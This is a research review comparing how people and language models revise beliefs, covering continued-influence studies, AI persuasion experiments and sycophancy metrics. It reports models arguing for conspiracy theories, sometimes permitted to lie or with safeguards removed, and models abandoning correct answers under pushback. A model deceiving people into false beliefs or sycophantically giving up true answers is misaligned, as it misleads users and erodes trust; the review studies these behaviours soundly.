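The cases had pushed the two groups 66 points apart. After the retraction, they were still 37 points apart, so about 57% of the effect survived. About 71% survived on two other measures.

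These percentages do not measure how often people refuse to correct an error, because the researchers never told the students that their theory was false, only that the two cases were no evidence for it. Students who saw no cases also thought successful firefighters took more risks, by 25.5 points. The retraction also left each student's written explanation intact. Anderson and colleagues think such explanations help a belief persist, and a second experiment, in which only some students wrote one, supported this.

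How much of a false belief survives also depends on how researchers withdraw the evidence for it. When Ross and colleagues also explained how impressions can outlast their evidence, most participants gave up their mistaken views of their own ability. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) misled people about details of a video they had watched. Some still endorsed the false details a week after an ordinary explanation of the deception. In a second study, with 439 participants, the effect disappeared when the explanation named and described the false details.

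### The warehouse fire

The continued influence effect is a related finding that people keep using information in their reasoning after it has been corrected, even if they remember the correction. The standard example is a story about a warehouse fire. *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) describes an experiment in which 64 students read 13 short reports on the investigation. One report stated that a closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. A later one stated that the closet had been empty. The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

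| When the correction came | Mentions of paint or gas, per student | Answers that implied careless storage, per student |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the next report | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Near the end of the story | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| No correction needed (the closet was empty from the start) | 1.0 | 1.3 |

More than 90% of the students in each corrected group remembered the correction, so forgetting can't explain the result. Johnson and Seifert also doubted that the result came from students failing to undo conclusions they had drawn before the correction. Students who read the correction immediately had little time to draw any, yet they mentioned the paint and gas about as often as students who read it later.

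A better explanation is that the correction leaves the fire's toxic fumes and explosions without a cause. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports later experiments in which people kept using the discredited information when it explained events, but not when the story mentioned it only in passing. Giving people another plausible cause reduced the effect, much as naming the right answer helped the small model in Tran's experiment more than objecting alone did.

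However, people may mention the paint without believing that it was there. When asked to suggest a cause for an explosion, they may name the only one the story offered. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes two experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) in which the control group read only a correction that named the paint and gas. This group referred to them as often as people who had first read the false report. Naming the materials may therefore be enough to bring them to mind.

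Laurent and colleagues repeated the original experiment in French with 44 people, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. The misled group gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers based on the false report, and the control group gave 15.8. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original. Because the control group never read about paint or gas, this replication also can't show whether the misled group believed the false report or was only influenced by reading about those materials.

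Across the literature, the remaining influence is small. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found an average correlation of −0.05, only just distinguishable from zero (P = 0.045). For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* corresponds to a difference of

2*r*/√(1 − *r*²)

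standard deviations, which here is about a tenth of one. Corrections worked less well when the false information had come from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. Warning people in advance can help too. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a detailed warning about the effect made it smaller, though some of it remained.

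### How far corrections move people

A study can find that some misinformation survives a correction even though the correction mostly worked. Suppose people who never heard a rumor rate it at 20 out of 100 for truth, people who heard it rate it at 60, and people who heard it and then a correction rate it at 24. The correction removed 36 of the 40 points the rumor had added. A researcher who compares the corrected group with those who never heard the rumor will report the remaining 4 points as evidence of continued influence.

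Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found an average correlation of 0.35 between correction and belief across 65 attempts to correct misinformation, equivalent to about three quarters of a standard deviation. Corrections worked much better on misinformation invented by researchers (0.48) than on real-world misinformation (0.14), and less well on political misinformation (0.15) than on health misinformation (0.27). People who read about a fictional warehouse fire have no stake in whether there were paint cans and have known about them for only a few minutes. Experiments using the warehouse story may therefore understate how firmly people hold on to errors they have believed for years.

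Researchers still disagree about whether corrections work against misinformation on science. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their meta-analysis, which found that attempts to correct such misinformation did not work on average. They are replying to Butler and colleagues, who maintain that corrections do work. The meta-analysis combined studies of debunking with studies of belief perseverance and continued influence. As the rumor example shows, researchers need to distinguish what a correction removes from what it leaves behind.

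In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported a "backfire effect" in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016), Wood and Porter tested 10,100 people on 52 issues, many of them politically divisive, and found no correction that backfired. They told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that people across the political spectrum generally moved at least part of the way toward the facts. People were especially willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. Party loyalty therefore affects how far people move toward the facts, but it rarely makes a correction strengthen a false belief.

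In *Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected*, Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, recorded how confident they were in their answers, told them the correct answers and later tested them again. People were more likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about. One explanation is that they were surprised to be wrong and so paid more attention to the right answer.

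Butterfield and Metcalfe's participants had little reason to doubt the answers the experimenter gave them, so the second test mainly measured what they remembered. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants had to decide whether to believe an adviser who might be wrong, and more confident people were harder to persuade. These results are compatible because high confidence is a good reason to doubt such an adviser and can also make a trusted correction more memorable.

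### Correcting a fact without changing an attitude

People can accept a correction to a false claim without changing their attitude toward the person who made it. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2020) ran experiments on misleading claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 US presidential campaign, including that crime was rising sharply. Some participants also read a correction based on official statistics, which showed that crime had fallen over the long term. The corrections made factual beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but did not noticeably change how favorably people viewed him.

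The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain why the correction changed Trump supporters' beliefs about crime but not their support for him. If the researchers had asked only about support for Trump, they might have concluded that his supporters ignored the correction.

These voters may still have been reasonable, since many things go into an opinion of a candidate and one wrong statistic may be a weak reason to abandon him. The woman in the congestion charge example might likewise accept that she had overestimated its effect on traffic and still support it because she wants cleaner air. Facts may still affect attitudes in other cases. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, where a model could supply dozens of claims about the issue itself, information changed attitudes.

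### Conspiracy theories, argued both ways

Conversations with a model can weaken false beliefs that are thought to be especially resistant to correction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The participants had apparently kept their beliefs partly because nobody had answered their particular reasons for them.

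But that experiment only tested persuasion in one direction, so it couldn't show whether people responded to the truth or to a persuasive model. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested both directions, with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The researchers randomly chose whether a model would argue for or against each participant's theory.

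| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

For each version of GPT-4o that was free to lie, the average effects in the two directions did not differ significantly. The experiments had no group that the model didn't try to persuade, but in earlier work with the same design, people who chatted with a model about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

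Large changes in belief were more common after true arguments than after false ones, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points toward the model's position, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. False arguments tended to make many people a little more suspicious, while true ones led a smaller number to drop the theory almost entirely.

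GPT-4o did worse when told to be accurate partly because it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could mislead by picking true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even though the prompt told it to promote them and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief fell by 14.0 points in those conversations.

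Correcting the false claims more than reversed their effect. Participants whom the first model had misled were told that it had probably given them false information, and then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This correction worked far better than the retraction in the firefighter experiment, and it resembles the detailed explanation that worked for Greenspan and Loftus. But participants gave their new rating right afterward, when they knew which answer the researchers thought was correct, so the result doesn't show whether the correction would last.

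People's willingness to post about the theory online changed differently from their belief in it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in its favor by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 with Grok 4, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately find plausible.

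These ratings concern factual beliefs, so they are closer to the experiments on models than policy ratings are, but they don't measure a capitulation rate. Participants began at about 55 on average, so most had no firm answer to abandon, and most of the change in ratings probably came from people who deferred without knowing the answer.

### Why the two failures are not opposites

In both the warehouse experiment and the usual pushback experiment on a model, a later message contradicts an earlier statement, and the researcher records whether the earlier statement still has an effect. But the later message is correct in the warehouse story and wrong in most pushback experiments. A reader who always believed the latest message would show no continued influence in the warehouse story, but would switch to Sydney in the Canberra case.

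Studies showing that people keep using discredited information measure how people respond when a false belief is corrected. They don't measure how often the same people would give up a true one. Comparing these people with a model that abandons correct answers therefore involves two different errors, keeping a false belief and giving up a true one.

A listener can both abandon correct answers and fail to correct wrong ones, or largely avoid both, so the two failures are not opposite ends of one scale. Tran's small model abandoned most of its correct answers after a challenge that gave no reasons, and it corrected few of its wrong ones. Students in the genetics course did much better on both counts after discussion. Because the students heard reasons and the model did not, these results don't show whether people or models do better in general.

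Some listeners are generally reluctant to change their answers, which makes them less likely to accept any correction, good or bad. Lee found this pattern after altering a model's activations to make it keep its answers. But listeners also differ in how well they tell good corrections from bad ones, and researchers can't measure that difference by testing only one kind. In the warehouse experiment, they could give some readers reliable evidence that the closet was empty, such as a photograph taken just before the fire, and then have an unreliable witness insist that it was full of paint.

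## Studies that give people and models the same material

Separate experiments on people and on models differ in their questions, challenges and scoring, as well as in who is being tested. Even Soffer and colleagues, who adapted Asch's experiment, compared his figure for people judging lines with models' answers to nine mixed tasks. A few research teams have instead shown models the same arguments that people had read and checked whether both changed their minds in the same cases.

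### Replies that changed someone's mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view changes awards a delta (Δ) to the reply that changed it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately, deciding whether it had changed their view.

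Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.079 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.178 (GPT-5.5). Because exactly half the replies had earned a delta, guessing would be right half the time, and the formula reduces to

kappa = 2 × accuracy − 1.

GPT-5.5 therefore matched the posters on about 59% of replies and GPT-4o-mini on about 54%.

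The models differed far more in how readily they accepted replies. The table converts the error rates of two models into acceptance rates.

| Model and role | Accepted replies that had persuaded the poster | Accepted replies that had not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 84% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 38% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, observing the poster | 24% | 17% |

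Judged by flip rate alone, the models in the first two rows would be at opposite extremes, but they were about equally bad at telling which replies had persuaded the poster. In the third row, the model read the same replies but predicted the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster. Its overall acceptance rate fell from about 80% to 20%, and the other seven models also became more resistant when they switched to predicting.

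Chen and colleagues call models like Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receptive and models like GLM-4.7 resistant. They base these labels on a comparison with a human acceptance rate of 50%, which they created by choosing equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies. Posters on the forum don't change their minds at that rate, so the labels don't show which models give in more easily than people.

Low agreement with the poster also doesn't prove that models judge arguments differently from people, because a second person reading the same post might disagree with the poster too. Chen and colleagues had no second reader. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so they seem to share a way of judging. Both posters and models found longer replies and replies with links more persuasive. Replies that used words absent from the original post were more likely to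 persuade posters but less likely to persuade models. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters and an average of 24% of models, though there were only about 60 such replies.

### Claims of fact, value and policy

An AI judge, GPT-5.1, sorted the posts into claims of value (44.7%), fact (28.0%) and policy (27.3%). Agreement between models and posters was similar for all three types, and no type made the models consistently more resistant or more receptive. This is evidence that the difference between facts and opinions doesn't explain every difference between people and models.

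This is weaker evidence about questions like what the capital of Australia is, because people rarely invite strangers to change their view on something they could look up. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, reproduce a post from the same forum arguing that high inflation is inevitable if revenue doesn't limit what a government can spend. That is a factual claim, but nobody can settle it by looking it up.

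The paired design also prevents any comparison of how firmly people hold the three kinds of claim. Each post contributed as many successful replies as unsuccessful ones, so the posters' acceptance rate would be 50% for facts, values and policies alike even if people on the forum gave up factual claims twice as readily as values. Agreement was also close to chance for all three kinds of claim, which left little room for it to be much lower on one than on another.

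### One simulated reader for each participant

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 391 UK adults about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated a statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read three comments from ChangeMyView, and rated the statement again. Six models then simulated every participant. Each prompt included the participant's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, and the same three comments.

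For five of the six models, the simulated final ratings were neither clearly too high nor clearly too low on average, but the individual predictions were much less accurate. GPT-5 Mini typically missed a participant's final rating by 0.82 of a step on the scale, yet it had the smallest average bias, about 0.01 of a step, because its overestimates and underestimates almost canceled out.

The models also changed their ratings more often than people did, but in smaller steps. Suppose 30 out of 100 people change their rating by two steps and 60 out of 100 simulated people change theirs by one. The average change is 0.6 steps in both groups, but twice as many simulated people changed their rating. A researcher who counted every change would conclude that the models were easier to persuade, while one who counted only changes of two steps or more would conclude that people were.

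The wording of the statement affected the models' responses more than people's. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, its simulated participants' support for the policy fell by 0.54 steps. When it was given the opposite statement, support fell by 0.05 steps. Real participants' support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 steps, respectively.

All six models failed when they also had to guess participants' first ratings. They produced too few strong opinions, and their final ratings were then significantly off. Demographic and personality details didn't reliably help. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could build up in longer simulations, because each round starts from the previous round's distorted ratings.

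They also found almost no correlation between people's and models' rankings of which comments were most convincing, partly because participants disagreed with one another. Even a perfect model of the average person would therefore have predicted individual rankings poorly. The models were much more consistent than the participants in which comments they ranked first, whichever participant they were simulating.

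In this study and the one by Chen and colleagues, the models played the role of another person. A model that predicts a participant will go from "agree" to "neutral" hasn't given up a position of its own. The results are therefore evidence about whether models can replace people in experiments, and much weaker evidence about how firmly a model keeps its own answers.

### Following a conversation turn by turn

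Moore and colleagues also asked participants for a new rating after each of GPT-5's messages. They sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. The first group, of 44 people, ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on the 100-point scale, while the second, of 40 people, ended about 44 points closer. The second group moved a long way early on and then moved partly back.

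The average for all 84 people is about 23 points, which is not typical of either group. But the clustering method always divides people into groups, and Moore and colleagues note that overall movement largely determined these two groups. People varied widely, but the data don't establish two distinct kinds of people.

They then had models play the participants. A judge model, GPT-5.4, read 50 conversations of each kind and scored how human the target of the persuasion seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0 and an ordinary prompted model scored 64.7. A third kind of target, which stored its beliefs in a small network, scored 81.3. In this network, for example, believing that short videos reduce attention spans made the target more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. The program split each message into claims, adjusted the beliefs they concerned, and then wrote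 a reply.

The scores of 64.7 and 80.0 are one model's ratings of how human the conversations look. In a separate test on a single topic, Moore and colleagues checked how closely each simulated user's beliefs matched those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. The average errors were 14.3 points for the network, 14.5 for the ordinary model and 15.1 for another real person. By this measure, the ordinary model matched people's beliefs no worse than another person did. It may reach plausible final ratings in an implausible way, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

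The ordinary model's behavior with a bad persuader is stronger evidence against it. In one conversation about government censorship of the internet, its rating went from 3 to 92 when the persuader only repeated one sentence declaring the statement true or false. When GPT-5 argued with it from the same starting rating, the rating moved by less than a point. Of the six persuaders, the one that repeated itself ranked second with the ordinary model and last with the network.

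Moore and colleagues didn't test the repetitive persuader on people, so they had to assume it would have done badly with them. The assumption is reasonable, since one-line messages persuaded far fewer people than conversations did in Jones and colleagues' third experiment.

### Judging whether a change looks reasonable

In some studies, people assess a model's changes of opinion but are not tested for changes in their own. Cheng and You had DeepSeek-R1 argue for claims from online debates while a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reported its opinion after each of three rounds. Forty-five annotators then assessed 149 transcripts. They judged that Llama had moved in a reasonable direction 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third. They rated the size of its changes at about 5 on a seven-point scale.

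Cheng and You fairly conclude that models can update their beliefs in a way that people find reasonable, but their instructions allowed almost any response to count. Depending on the message, a receiver could reasonably become more supportive, become more opposed or keep the same view. The annotators didn't give their own opinions before and after reading the arguments, so nobody knows whether they would have changed their views as much as the model did, or at all. The same model abandoned nearly all its correct answers in Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, so sensible responses in a debate about seatbelt laws don't show that a model will keep a correct answer when someone argues against it.

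Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that simulated participants who seem human, or who match people well in one experiment, won't necessarily match people in the next. They cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. The models also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, so counting only the successes would have made the simulation look far better than it was.

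For studies that test a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues prefer to correct simulated results with a smaller human sample. Suppose simulated users give up 40% of their correct answers in 10,000 conversations. Researchers run 200 of the same conversations with people, and in those 200 the simulated users give up 42% and the people 30%. The simulated rate is 12 points too high, so the researchers subtract 12 points from 40% and estimate 28% for the whole set. This works only if the 200 conversations are representative of the rest, and a correction measured on opinions would not apply to questions about capital cities.

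### How real users answer a chatbot that disagrees

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) searched WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, for replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Huang then compared the user's next message with one a model wrote in the user's place. The main analysis covers 855 challenges and 922 endorsements.

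Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulated user, played by GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. Dividing the conversations by whether an AI judge considered the assistant correct shows that these equal rates come from two opposite tendencies.

| Who replied | Challenge, assistant correct | Challenge, assistant wrong | Endorsement, assistant correct | Endorsement, assistant wrong |
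|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real users | 19.3% | 23.8% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.1% | 48.8% | 16.2% | 58.1% |

Real users reacted mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, whereas GPT-6 Luna, when playing those users, reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It disputed the assistant even more often when the assistant wrongly agreed with the user than when it wrongly disagreed. In one conversation, a user argued that, to an outside observer, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that the observer never sees it happen. The real user restated the argument, but GPT-6 Luna objected that the fall takes infinite time only because of the coordinate system, refuting the position it was supposed to hold.

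Part of this result depends on which replies count as pushback. GPT-6 Luna claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request after 21.2% of challenges, while real users did so after 5.7%. Huang did not count these replies as pushback, but about half of them seemed to insist on the original point in other words. If all of them counted, GPT-6 Luna would respond to disagreement about as much as real users do. The large effect of correctness remains under either definition.

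Other simulated users behaved differently, so a flaw in one may not appear in another. In a smaller sample of 200 conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. It distinguished between challenges and endorsements at least as much as real users did, but it pushed back far more often than they did. Claude Haiku 4.5 was closer to real users overall, pushing back after 13.5% of challenges and 7.1% of endorsements.

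The 20.5% for real users is a poor measure of how firmly people hold their views. Huang selected unusually clear challenges, and in a random sample of 50, only 8–10% of users pushed back. The main figures also leave out people who stopped replying. A user who doesn't push back hasn't necessarily changed their mind, since only 2.1% of those who replied to a challenge acknowledged the assistant's point. Most neither argued nor conceded, and the transcripts don't show what they believed afterward.

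### Simulated users who know too much

GPT-6 Luna's behavior fits what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when imagining someone who doesn't know it. A prompt can tell a model to play someone who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, but the model still has the information that the capital is Canberra. This matters less on questions of taste, which have no correct answer for the model to reveal.

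On checkable questions, a simulated user that knows more than the people it represents can distort measurements of both capitulation (giving up a correct answer) and repair (accepting a correction). Suppose half of people's correct answers are lucky guesses, and people give up 70% of the lucky answers and 10% of those they know. Overall, they give up 40% of their correct answers. A simulated user that knows every answer but otherwise behaves the same way would give up only 10%, so it would understate the danger of a deceptive persuader. A simulated user playing a mistaken person may also accept a correction too easily, because the model can recognize that the correction is true and real people often can't.

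Huang's concern about sycophancy tests is that a simulated user will press hardest when the assistant is wrong and ought to give way. This concern applies to tests in which the simulated user decides whether to object, but less to the experiment by Tang and colleagues, whose simulated user always had to defend a false assumption. The risk in that experiment is that a well-informed model will invent better arguments for the assumption than a person who sincerely believed it would.

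Telling a model to use less knowledge helps only partly. Huang instructed GPT-6 Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Its pushback against wrong endorsements fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, but its pushback against wrong challenges fell only from 53.7% to 52.0%. If excess knowledge were the whole explanation, the second rate should have fallen more. Huang did not measure what the users or the simulators knew, and the new instructions also mentioned the behavior the experiment measured.

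A more reliable approach is to limit the information the simulated user receives. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) simulated schoolchildren answering questions about a text. To imitate a child's working memory, their program extracts a limited number of statements from the text and answers using only those. This brought the simulated answers closer to those of real pupils.

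*KnowSim* (2026) tracks which concepts a simulated user doesn't know, struggles with or knows well, and updates this record after every turn. The simulated user can't bring up concepts it doesn't know, and it makes mistakes on those it struggles with. But its knowledge can never decline during a conversation. That is sensible for simulating someone who is learning from an assistant, but it means the simulation can't represent a person who accepts a false argument and gives up something they knew.

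### The same checkable questions

None of these studies gave people and models the same checkable questions and then the same one-sided pushback. The nearest match is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), in which people and models judged the same debates and the researchers scored their accuracy. In one experiment, the judges heard the debate and then discussed it in groups of one person and two models.

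The study separates judges into "grounded" and "erroneous" groups. Grounded models were right 83.7% of the time before the debate and 98.8% after it. Since only 1.2% of their judgments were wrong after the debate, they must have given up at most about 1.4% of their correct judgments and corrected at least 93% of their wrong ones. After the discussion that followed, their accuracy was no longer distinguishable from its starting level.

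Accuracy for models in the erroneous group rose from 22.1% to 32.6% after the debate, an increase that could be due to chance. People in the erroneous group ended up more accurate than these models. They also grew more confident as their accuracy rose, whereas the models stayed highly confident throughout. Whether models or people revise better therefore depends on their initial accuracy, and a comparison that used only questions the models first got right would have missed the models' main weakness.

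A debate is an easier test of firmness than pushback, because one side argues for the correct answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B judged claims about Covid and the climate. Both models became more accurate when a single adviser argued for the correct verdict and much less accurate when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Hearing two opposing sides made their judgments more robust, especially for the weaker model. So the 1.4% ceiling for grounded models could be far too low for models that hear only the wrong side.

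Advice experiments can also give people and models the same task. Pohl and colleagues mention one by Rieger and Roesler (2026), in which models moved their estimates toward advice far more readily than people did and rarely kept their first estimate. This difference is hard to interpret without knowing whether the models could see their first estimates, because in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer far less often when it could see that answer.

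## How to put a model's flip rate beside a human figure

Until an experiment gives people and models the same checkable questions and the same pushback, anyone comparing them has to take one figure from a study of models and one from a study of people. Sometimes the two figures measure different quantities, and sometimes they measure the same quantity under such different conditions that the comparison means little.

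### Why an average shift doesn't give a flip rate

Suppose everyone in two groups of 100 people rates their support for a congestion charge at 70 out of 100 and then hears an argument against it. In the first group, everyone moves 10 points, to 60. In the second, 20 people move 50 points, to 20, and the other 80 don't move. The average attitude shift is 10 points in both groups, but nobody in the first group has changed sides and 20 people in the second have.

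At most, the average sets a ceiling. If everyone starts at *s*, the average shift is *d*, and nobody moves away from the persuader, the share who cross the midpoint of 50 must be below

*d*/(*s* − 50).

For a 10-point shift, the ceiling is 50% when people start at 70 and about 22% when they start at 95. In real experiments, people start at different points on the scale, so a researcher would need each person's two ratings. With those, the researcher could simply count who crossed.

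Economists who study voting use a measure that is closer to a capitulation rate. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who act as a message urges, among those who would not have done so without it. This leaves out people who already agreed, much as a capitulation rate leaves out questions the model got wrong at first. Let *u* be the share who support a policy without the message and *m* the share who support it after the message. If the message pushes nobody the other way, the persuasion rate is

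(*m* − *u*)/(1 − *u*).

If a message raises support from 20% to 36%, it has persuaded 16 of the 80 people in every 100 who would otherwise have been opposed, which is a persuasion rate of 20%. The same 16-point rise from 80% to 96% would give a persuasion rate of 80%. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) notes that an average effect can be small because few people were left to persuade or because the message persuaded few of them.

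The condition that nobody moves the other way also matters. In the first example, the message could have put off all 20 original supporters and persuaded 36 other people, which would make the persuasion rate 36/80, or 45%. As *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) explains, nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message, so the data alone give only a range, here from 20% to 45%.

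### A four-way table with a control

For checkable questions, four counts are enough to calculate most of the useful rates. Four more from a control without pressure show how much of each rate the pushback caused. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The user then disputes every answer, proposing a wrong answer where the model was right and the correct one where it was wrong. In the control, the user only asks for the answer again.

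| First answer | Right after challenge | Wrong after challenge | Right after control | Wrong after control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right (70) | 49 | 21 | 63 | 7 |
| Wrong (30) | 18 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

The capitulation rate is 21/70, or 30%, and the repair rate is 18/30, or 60%. In the control, the model lost 10% of its correct answers and fixed 20% of its wrong ones. The challenge therefore added 20 percentage points to capitulation and 40 to repair.

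The model accepted correct challenges more often than incorrect ones, by 30 points before subtracting the control and 20 points after. This difference would be about zero for a model that gave way equally often to both kinds of challenge, whatever its overall flip rate. Neither the flip rate (39%) nor the final accuracy (67%, against 69% in the control) shows that this model responds to correct challenges twice as much as to incorrect ones.

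One can also apply Jun and Lee's formula. The challenge made the model drop 14 (22%) of the 63 correct answers it would have kept if simply asked again. This assumes that the challenge never led the model to keep an answer it would otherwise have dropped.

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that can read images. A program drew each image and calculated the answers, such as whether a stack of blocks would tip over. The user asserted another answer, with or without a reason, or said that the answer might be different. In the control, the user wrote "Please give your final answer." The table shows the flip rates for five of the models, minus their flip rates in the control.

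| Model | Capitulation (points) | Repair (points) | Repair minus capitulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.2 | 15.4 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 10.8 | 28.0 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.2 | 35.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.9 | 58.4 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5 | 39.6 | −22.9 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the firmest of the ten models, but GPT-5.6 Sol favored true challenges over false ones by the widest margin. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash favored false challenges over true ones, by a slightly larger margin. The control changed some figures a lot. For example, Gemini corrected 37.5% of its errors after a challenge, but it would have corrected about 22% if the user had only asked for a final answer.

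The last column is a rough guide, because the questions a model gets wrong are usually harder than those it gets right. All ten models corrected the fewest errors on questions about what would happen if part of the picture changed. A model could therefore score below zero partly because it couldn't work out why the correct answer was right. Comparing true and false challenges on questions of similar difficulty would reduce this problem.

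The wording of the control also matters. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six small open models on seven sets of questions. The models lost 10.3% of their correct answers when the prompt asked them to double-check, and 19.7% when it contained six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully. They lost 66.5% when it contained six lines stating a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. The excess over control is 56 or 47 points, depending on the control.

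Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts raised the loss to 79.4%, only 13 points more than with no speaker. Most of the loss didn't depend on having anyone to conform to, so comparing the 79.4% with Asch's results would wrongly treat all of it as social pressure.

Human studies need the control too. In *From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level of Knowledge* (Defays, 2025), 41 students answered 60 two-option questions twice and changed 20% of their answers, though nobody disputed them. The chance formula that Jones and colleagues used gives a similar figure, 18%, for their participants' average confidence of 64%. Because the two studies used different people and questions, this is only weak support for the formula, and it doesn't show that it works for answers people feel sure of.

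### One tempting comparison

Yang and colleagues found that models adopted a wrong answer to a plain fact in 1.3% of conversations. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model talked people out of a correct answer in 61% of first conversations, even though they had been about 91% confident in it. Both figures measure changes to a wrong answer on a checkable question, but they don't by themselves show that models are now far firmer than people.

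| | Models (1.3%) | People (61%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Common facts and basic clinical facts | Puzzles and surprising facts, of which a trial group got 47% right |
| Prior confidence | Not measured | About 91% |
| Challenge | Three scripted messages that repeated the wrong answer, most with an added appeal | Up to five minutes of live argument, with permission to lie |
| Challenger | A user | "An advisor" |
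| Instructions | None beyond the question | A warning that the advisor might be wrong |
| Stakes | None | Course credit for taking part, nothing for accuracy |
| What counts as giving way | The last reply endorses the wrong answer | The person picks the other of two options |
| No-pressure control | None | None, but a chance baseline of about 5% |

The difference in difficulty alone makes the comparison unsafe. Yang and colleagues' example of a plain fact was the capital of France, with the user insisting on Lyon. Jones and colleagues also asked for the capital of France, with Paris and Los Angeles as the options, but only to check that participants were paying attention. They excluded anyone who got such a question wrong, and no adviser argued for Los Angeles. The 61% comes entirely from questions the researchers chose because people found them hard, and many of the correct answers were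 probably lucky guesses.

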